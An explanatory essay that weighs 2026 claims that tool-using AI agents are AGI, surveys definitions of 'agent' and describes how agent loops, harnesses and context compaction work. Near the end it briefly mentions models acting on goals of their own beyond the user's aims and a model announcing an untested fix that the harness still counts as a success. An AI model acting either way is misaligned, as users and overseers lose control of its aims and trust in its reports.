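# Do AI agents that use tools amount to artificial general intelligence?

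## The claim that tool-using agents are AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In 2026 several investors and company leaders said AGI had arrived. They often pointed to agents, which are systems in which a language model runs other programs, step after step, to reach a goal a person has set.

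An AI agent consists of a language model, tools, and a harness, the ordinary software that connects them. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Tools are programs outside the model that run at its request, such as a web browser, a calendar, a code interpreter or another model. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstration video included booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A language model alone can only answer a request for a court on Thursday at six with advice, because its only output is text. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as an instruction to open the club's website. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text or images that the model processes next.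 If the six o'clock slot is taken, the model's next request may be for seven, or for the user's calendar. The harness also manages memory. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes notes that the model can keep and search during long jobs.

### Who made the claim, and on what grounds

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, published the fullest version of the claim in January. *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and divides that ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Sequoia credits pre-training with the original success of ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning comes from letting the model do more computation before it answers, which OpenAI's o1 model introduced in late 2024. Iteration means trying something, seeing what went wrong and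 trying again. As evidence of iteration, Sequoia points to agents that work for long stretches, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which the firm believed had crossed a threshold only weeks before.

In their worked example, a founder asks an agent to find a head of developer relations whom senior engineers would respect and who enjoys being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn by job title and gets hundreds of profiles, but it can learn little from them about who is good. It then searches YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers, keeps those whose talks drew an audience, and checks their Twitter accounts. About a dozen have a real following. The agent looks for those who have posted less lately, on the theory that they may be losing interest in their jobs, and three names remain. One has just started a new job and another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts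 an email to the third. The search takes 31 minutes.

The story illustrates iteration well, since nobody specified the steps in advance. But it is weak evidence. The founder and the agent are unnamed, and the story ends before the candidate replies, so readers can't tell whether the guess about her was right.

The authors say openly, "We are investors," and call their definition functional, not technical. They also acknowledge that agents hallucinate (present falsehoods as facts), lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. The essay is inconsistent about how long agents can work. It first compares them to people who can work alone for hours, then estimates near the end that an agent can work reliably for about 30 minutes. Later models have far exceeded that figure, but in January the comparison claimed more than the authors' own estimate supported.

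Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim in March on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could do Huang's job, in the sense of starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, though he called his own definition ridiculous. He asked whether that was five or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." They were discussing OpenClaw, which *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a popular kind of agent that can run on any of the leading companies' models. Huang reasoned that Fridman's definition didn't require the company to last. He said an agent might produce a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the business might then fold. He put the chance of 100,000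 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Huang thought it possible for an agent to build such a company, but he was not reporting that one had. He reached that answer by counting a short-lived hit as enough to meet "start, grow, and run." Kahn adds that Fridman's test is narrower than most definitions of AGI, because a successful business may not require every human cognitive skill.

In late August Huang told investors on an earnings call that AGI had arrived for many tasks. He cited AVO, an agent system that runs Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's own harness. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the call in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). AVO had achieved a perfect score on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI copes with unfamiliar games. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that a perfect score on the demonstration set is not a perfect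 score on the benchmark. Huang also described AGI as a senseless milestone on the same call, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Asked about AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* links the remark to Astra's skill at operating a computer. Brockman said progress had until then depended on people writing connectors, the custom code that links an AI to one piece of software. An agent that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can work in programs that have no connector. Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition.

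A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. The question once had legal weight because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied contractual terms to AGI. Brockman answered that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from another outlet. In Siegler's view, AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said much the same.

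Three days after the release, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. He also promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that Nvidia sells. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with a call on the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) notes that Huang no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company.

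By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were talking about the stage after AGI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, with safeguards in place before each advance.

### The first replies

The AGI Society, an association of researchers with its own conference and journal, examined the two September statements a week after Astra's release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, but noted that the field accepts none of them as the definitive test of AGI.

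Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The society also warned that what several systems achieve together is not necessarily something Astra can do alone, which bears directly on agents.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang and Sequoia both have one, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that the claim is false.

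Two Australian specialists gave different reasons for doubt in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected that people would soon find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, though he did not name one. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the judgement. But if nobody can measure AGI, nobody can show that Astra falls short of it either, so it follows at most that the companies should not have announced it.

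Researchers who worked on AGI before the term became a business slogan also disagreed. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, spoke to Ben Goertzel, who said Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach wanted a system that learns better than people do from much less reading. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. He argued that breadth is separate from level of skill, and that those models were already broad even when they were barely articulate. If he is right, the "AGI era" began well before models could use tools, and agents have made an already general system more capable.

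At least one firm, Forrester, agreed with the September claim. Its paper *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses a definition the consultancy had published in August 2025, which describes AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester places Astra at the first of four stages, "competent AGI". Its analysts were satisfied with Astra's tool-building, because it had written its own code libraries in the middle of a test. They decided that its learning barely qualified, since what it learns disappears at the end of the run, and they judged collaboration the weakest of the three. Forrester's verdict is more credible because it set its criteria before seeing the result. But stage one requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with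 a definition that requires autonomy across domains.

### The argument in three premises

Few of the people who made the claim set out their reasoning in full. Put together, it comes to this:

1. A system that can do a stated range of work is AGI.
2. What a system does with tools, memory and other models counts as its own ability.
3. Present agents do that range of work.

If all three premises are true, present agents are AGI. But the first and third premises must refer to the same range of work, and it is easy to change the range by accident. If the range is wide, such as everything a well-educated adult can do, the first premise is easy to accept but the third is very hard to establish. A narrow range, such as launching one lucky app, makes the third premise easy to establish and the first hard to accept. Sequoia's definition, "figuring things out", doesn't specify a range, so an enthusiast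 and a sceptic can both accept it and still disagree about every agent they see.

Proponents usually don't argue for the second premise. Sequoia addresses it in a footnote, saying that how an AI gets something done is "of less concern than the fact that it happens". Brockman gave more of a reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer suggested that agents became far more useful once they could write things down, and asked whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that where memories are stored is a detail, whether in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad of notes. He said the real question is whether the system as a whole can learn from its user and adapt.

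Johnson treats the same details as part of the question. When OpenAI speaks of systems "generally smarter than humans", she wants to know which tools, memory and other scaffolding the comparison allows. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, because people give someone credit for a sum done on paper but not for a tax return an accountant filled in. Using a scratchpad looks more like doing the sum on paper, while having a second model do the hard part looks more like using the accountant.

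The third premise is empirical, but it is hard to settle partly because people can disagree about what counts as doing the work. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. One task done by an older model is weak evidence about Astra, but it shows that an agent can finish a job without doing it alone. Whether that job counts as a success depends on whether the definition of AGI requires autonomy or only the result.

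### One general model, or many parts

The word "system" in these premises covers two different designs. In one, a single general model does nearly all the thinking, and tools extend what it can do. The tennis booking can work this way. The same model interprets the web page, chooses the hour and fills in the form, and it could still plan the booking without a browser. Brockman backs this design. In April he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models would go all the way to AGI, and in September he described OpenAI's aim as one system on one unified stack.

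The other design spreads the ability across many parts. An orchestrator, the component that divides up a task, might send a contract to a model tuned for law and the accounts to a model tuned for finance, when neither could do the other's job. Sequoia's list of agents that a company can hire, now or soon, includes products that could serve as such parts, including one for legal work, one for recruiting and one for security testing, but nothing on the list connects them. Calling this design AGI requires an argument that a set of narrow abilities amounts to a general one, a step that isn't needed when the claim is about a single broad model.

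Many agents rely partly on their model and partly on the software around it, and the balance can shift. Nvidia built AVO without changing the weights of Claude Opus 5. It added a memory that persists when the model's working text fills up and a supervisor that steps in when the agent keeps repeating itself without progress, and the score on the demonstration games rose steeply. With Astra, the balance has shifted partly toward the model. Brockman said that some of the written instructions OpenAI had painstakingly prepared for its models during the year now make Astra perform worse, and he compared them to training wheels. Two agents may therefore book the same court equally well even if one relies mostly on its model and the other mostly on its software.

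## What the word "agent" means

The argument that present agents are AGI relies on a word that computer scientists have struggled to define for more than thirty years. In *Intelligent Agents*, an early survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses mainstream AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Thirty years later, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the same remark in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He had by then gathered 211 definitions of the word from people on Twitter, which a model sorted into 13 groups.

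Some definitions of "agent" cover almost any device that responds to its surroundings, while others cover only software that contains a language model. The claim that agents can do a given task may therefore be bold under one definition and trivial under another.

### Definitions from AI theory

The broadest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program may only receive keystrokes and output text. The agent function assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, Roli writes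 this function as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of these histories and A is the set of actions.

The book's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. That rule is a complete agent function. The definition doesn't require the function to be clever, and the slides list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig accept that one could treat even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but they write that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" of what is and isn't an agent.

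Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in a less familiar sense. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times. The wasp is autonomous in the everyday sense, since nobody is directing it, but not in their sense, because it can't learn that its plan is failing.

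Wooldridge and Jennings proposed a narrower definition, which they called the weak notion of agency. It has four parts:

- autonomy, meaning that the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of language;
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
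- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding to events.

Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion of an agent adds ideas that people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. To decide when such language is reasonable, they drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls something an intentional system if people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything can qualify, including a light switch, which in an example they quote from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham could be described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description matches the switch's behaviour but is useless because everyone has a simpler explanation. They concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires this kind of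 language. By that definition, whether something is an agent depends partly on how well the observer understands how it works.

Wooldridge later distinguished agents from intelligent agents in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter. He defined an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment "in order to meet its design objectives". A thermostat meets this definition, and so does xbiff, a small program that watches for incoming email and changes an icon on the screen. An *intelligent* agent must also have reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Pro-activeness is easy to achieve in a stable world, since any ordinary computer procedure pursues a goal in the sense that its author wrote it to produce a certain result. It is harder when conditions change while the procedure is running. An intelligent agent has to detect that its plan no longer works, or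 that the goal no longer matters, without becoming so responsive that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge regarded that balance as an unsolved design problem.

### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to replace these descriptions with an experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. By this definition the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, even though both are well suited to the result they produce.

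In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30.

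If the experimenters change q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to detect the change. If they instead change the ice so that p falls to 0.25, and the cheese stays on the right, the mouse usually slips the wrong way, so it does better by setting off to the left. Until the experimenters make one of these changes, they can't tell a cheese-seeking mouse from one that always runs right out of habit.

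The general method uses a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. Experimenters change each variable's mechanism, the rule by which it depends on the others, and record which other mechanisms shift in response. A variable whose mechanism shifts is a decision. To find the decision's goal, they cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the decision rule still responds to changes in that variable, the variable is a goal and not just a means to one. The mouse's position fails this check because the mouse has no reason to care about its position once it no longer affects the cheese.

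The results for simple machines are less intuitive. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in a cold room, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

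A language model's weights are also usually frozen while people use it. But if a coding agent reads that a familiar command now deletes files, it can stop using that command. A strict reader could object that the agent's policy is the same and only its input has changed. However, Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they point out that ordinary language is an easy way to inform people. A model that adapts after reading a sentence seems to meet the same standard, at least for changes it can understand.

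### What builders mean by "agent"

Engineers who sell or build these systems usually care about whether the model or the code decides the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides "agentic systems" into workflows, where language models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that always writes marketing copy and then translates it is a workflow, however good the copy. It would become an agent if the model could decide to research the product first or to rewrite the copy after seeing a poor translation.

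Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern is hard to classify as either a workflow or an agent. A central model divides a task into parts that nobody specified in advance, gives them to other models and combines the results. Anthropic lists the pattern as a workflow, presumably because code fixes the sequence of dividing, delegating and combining. That is defensible, but the model still determines how to divide the task, which is the most consequential decision.

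OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" differently, for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as booking a restaurant. It defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI therefore treats an agent as a way of carrying out a workflow, whereas Anthropic treats it as an alternative to one. The guide excludes applications that contain a language model but don't let it control the work, including simple chatbots and programs that label the mood of a text. It also says an agent should recognise when it has finished, correct its actions if needed, and hand control back to the user if it fails.

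OpenAI's sample code applies the word "agent" more loosely than its definition does. In one example, the user asks an agent for the capital of the United States, which an ordinary chatbot could answer, and the software ends a run as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion about the term that he knows of. The company has used the word for AI that works independently, for a product that operates a web browser, and for a programming kit.

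*What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) gives the definition used by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. A system is an agent if it uses a language model to "decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the program's steps run. Ou treats this as a scale, based on who decides what each step produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available. The lowest level is a program whose logic is written entirely by people. The next levels are a single model call, a chain of calls, a router that selects a path, and a state machine, in which the model moves between defined stages. The highest level is an agent that builds and remembers its own tools. Ou's example is Voyager, which learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them in later runs.

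Willison's own definition is the shortest: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop a stopping point. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but didn't because a subagent gets its goal from another model. He also chose not to make memory a separate requirement, since the record of earlier steps already serves as short-term memory.

### The definitions applied to six systems

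To see the differences, suppose the chess program searches ahead through possible moves and the chatbot can search the web before answering. The pipeline has a model summarize every incoming email and then files the summary. The coding agent edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. In the team, a lead agent gives parts of a programming job to copies of itself.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot with search | Pipeline with one model call | Coding agent | Team of subagents |
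|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its designers | If it can take in changed rules | If it can learn of the change | Only with its designers | If it can learn of the change | As one agent |
| Anthropic | No | No | Borderline | No | Yes | Depends on how much code fixes |
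| OpenAI | No | No | Borderline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ou | No | No | Yes, low on the scale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Willison | No | No | If it can search repeatedly | No | Yes | Yes |

Only a few of these verdicts, such as the one on the thermostat, come directly from the sources. The others come from applying each definition's wording, and some are debatable. The chess program, for instance, responds to its opponent and pursues a win, but it has no social ability unless exchanging moves counts as communication.

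The coding agent is the only system on the list that comes close to meeting every definition without qualification. However it behaves, the chess program fails all four of the builders' definitions because it contains no language model. A human being would fail them too. These definitions describe a way of building software, whereas the older ones and the causal test can apply to a system made of anything. The definitions also can't be ranked neatly from weak to strong, because the causal test excludes a thermostat that Wooldridge's 1999 definition includes, yet it may include a chess program that Anthropic's excludes.

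The chatbot is borderline because builders emphasise different criteria. OpenAI emphasises independence from the user, and a chatbot has little of that when a person reads each answer before anything else happens. Ou emphasises control over the next step, and a chatbot that decides whether to search has some. The pipeline has no such control because its code fixes every step. It may still produce the same summaries as an agent, so a system that doesn't qualify as an agent doesn't necessarily do worse work.

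The number of agents in the team depends on the definition. By Willison's, every subagent is an agent. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm groups decisions by the goal they serve, so a team with one shared goal counts as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it, because in their example the algorithm merges a human with a robot assistant. Merging copies of one model seems less strange. A claim about what "an agent" has achieved may therefore describe one running model or a large group of them.

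### Agency as a matter of degree

Some researchers describe agency by its dimensions rather than argue over where its boundary lies. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

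Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 1, a system automates a single task and the person in charge directly oversees all the others. At level 3, it does most tasks but needs that person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on the kind of environment it is in. The environment may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that people must turn the system's output into real effects. Complete control of a simulation scores 3 for efficacy, the same as slight influence over physical objects.

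At the lowest level of goal complexity, a system can pursue a single goal directly. At level 4, it divides a goal into many subgoals and balances them, and at level 5 it can also generate its own goals. Generality is the range of work a system can do. Level 1 covers one task, such as a single game, and level 2 covers a family of similar tasks. A level 3 system works across several different domains, a level 4 system across most human cognitive domains, and a level 5 system across all of them.

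Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, not measurements, and both language models are now old, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Waymo's car acts with far less supervision than ChatGPT-3.5 and has more direct effects on the world, but it can only drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but the same on generality. Tools don't explain all of the difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better at reasoning. Still, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the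 same model can have a very different profile when developers change its tools, memory or surroundings.

### Agency and generality are independent

It is clearer to use "agency" for autonomy, efficacy and the pursuit of goals, and "generality" for the range of tasks a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead call generality one of the core properties that constitute agency. On that definition, a system could become more agentic just by becoming broader, and the strongest agents would be general by definition. Their own material supports separating the two, since they acknowledge that some of the definitions they surveyed don't explicitly mention generality, and they describe AlphaGo as an agent while giving it nearly the lowest score for generality.

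Agency and generality can occur separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a chess AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The paper contrasts it with a language model trained only to model human text, which is not goal-directed even though human text covers nearly every subject. Developers usually add goal-directedness through further training. They can also get it from the original model, which already has this breadth, by describing a goal in the prompt, so that the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the opposite case of agents that pursue goals competently in chess or Go but may not act coherently in wider environments.

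Being an agent is therefore no evidence of being general. The label describes how a system works, and evidence of generality has to come from the variety of tasks it can do or learn. A general model also does not have to be much of an agent. A model that only answers questions could cover an enormous range of subjects while taking no action and leaving every decision to the user. This makes Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that the first large language models were already AGI at least coherent, whether or not it is correct.

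The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that chooses the best actions across every environment a computer could simulate. Like the vacuum cleaner, AIXI perceives and acts, but its generality comes from the enormous set of environments that Hutter built into the theory. No computer can carry out the calculation it requires.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, makes the best case for a closer connection between agency and intelligence. It describes agency in AI systems as "a core element of how they can become more intelligent", rather than just an extra capacity that widens what they can do. The paper argues that when agency emerged in nature, it brought advantages in learning and problem-solving that drove the development of intelligence. Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy supports part of this argument.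 An agent that learns from its own perceptions can succeed in many environments, while one with fixed assumptions fails when an assumption stops being true.

Agency may well help systems become general, and the two may often occur together in advanced AI, but agency doesn't produce generality in every case. The same natural history that produced general intelligence also produced the sphex wasp, which can't cope with a caterpillar that has moved a few inches.

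### The objection that agents have no goals of their own

Many philosophers think "agent" is the wrong word for all these systems. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) gives both the technical definition of agency and the standard philosophical one, which is the capacity to act intentionally. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says the philosophical definition is a problem for AI because philosophers commonly explain intentional actions by the agent's mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and nobody has established that AI systems have mental states in that sense.

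Other versions of the objection concern where a system's goals come from. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people outside the system define its goals, whereas philosophers expect an agent to deliberate about goals it has set for itself. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) draws on the Aristotelian tradition and bases agency on intrinsic desires and motivations that shape a self. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would call a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Willison is happy to use the technical term but agrees that AI agents can't form their own goals or take responsibility for what they do. On these views, a coding agent that spends all night on a user's request is closer to an elaborate instrument than to an agent in the philosophical sense.

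The usual reply is that a system can pursue a goal without having chosen it. Lawyers pursue their clients' claims, and in law an "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls AI agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. It does not claim that they want anything, fear failure or enjoy success. Kenton and colleagues' test also does not depend on where a goal came from. The mouse passes if it changes direction when the cheese moves, whether its taste for cheese came from evolution or from an experimenter.

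A critic could object that comparing AI agents with lawyers is too generous, because a lawyer also has personal aims, agreed to take the case and could drop it. That difference matters a great deal for responsibility and blame, but much less for capability, since who chose a goal doesn't affect whether the system can reach it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper about software engineering, distinguishes the technical term "agent" from moral agency for similar reasons, but argues that engineers need to consider both.

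The objection also simplifies what present systems do. A person who asks for a working program rarely lists the subgoals, so the agent must identify them, and when it starts subagents it sets their goals too. Models don't always stay within the user's aims, either. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes a tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own, which the organisation calls implicit agency. This falls short of the deliberate choice that philosophers have in mind, but a system that acts this way is no longer just carrying out its user's wishes.

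## How an agent system is built

A coding agent meets nearly every definition of "agent", yet its core program is short. Most of the engineering around that program deals with long tasks, in which the record of earlier steps becomes too long for the model to process, or an early mistake spoils hours of later work.

### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Leaving out the details, Codex and similar agents run a program like this:

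```
context = instructions + list of tools + user's request

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context

    if reply contains no tool request:
        show reply to the user and stop

    for each tool request in reply:
        if the rules allow it:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
        add result to context

    if the turn limit or budget has run out: stop
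    if context is nearly full: replace old parts with a summary
```

The model runs only at the line `reply = model(context)` and, in some harnesses, to write the summary. Ordinary software does everything else and follows the same rules whether the task is booking a tennis court or preparing a tax return.

In Codex, the context starts with general instructions, a list of tools, rules on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and the user's request. The tool list gives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. One tool runs commands on the user's computer, another searches the web, and another updates a written plan. The model can't open files itself, so to read README.md it writes a structured request that names the command tool, the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the context,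 with an ID that links them to the request.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one task from start to finish. A user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins.

| Turn | What the model writes | What the harness does | What the context gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the tests | Runs them | A report of three failures |
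| 2 | Requests to read the file and its tests | Reads both | The contents of both files |
| 3 | A request to edit the file, then one to run the tests again | Makes the edit, then runs the tests | A report that all three tests pass |
| 4 | A sentence saying that the bug is fixed | Shows the sentence to the user and stops | Nothing more |

The model chose every step, including running the tests again after the edit. The harness had no rule requiring the second test run. If the model had announced a fix in turn 3 without testing it, the loop would have ended the same way, and the harness would have labelled the run a "success", which means only that the model finished normally.

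The harness controls which requests take effect. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require a person's consent for the rest. When the harness refuses a request, the refusal goes into the context like any other result, and the model usually tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't continue.

Codex sends the whole history again with every request because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The total text sent during a task therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a task of 10 steps sends 55,000 tokens, and a task of 100 steps sends about five million. OpenAI's servers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work, but only when the new text begins with exactly the old text. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an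 inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse.

### Keeping a long task going

Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. The model's recall gets worse well before the window is full, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the way models relate every token to every other token. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million such pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. A larger window therefore helps less than its size suggests, and developers try to keep the context short.

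Harnesses can easily remove the wrong things. Many models write private reasoning before they act, and some harnesses discard it after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol played unfamiliar puzzle games in such a harness. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. Once OpenAI kept the reasoning, the model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

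The same harness dropped the oldest messages whenever the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model could lose a rule it had discovered on the first level before a later level required it. The context window also stayed nearly full for much of the task, which can make the model slightly worse. OpenAI switched to compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, and the two changes together roughly tripled the model's score on the public games.

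Compaction also loses information. Claude Code has the model summarise its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and leaving out redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary may omit a detail that looked unimportant at the time, or an instruction from the start of the conversation, such as a warning never to touch the billing records. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request. Its developer guide also describes a less drastic option, which is to delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again while keeping a record of the requests.

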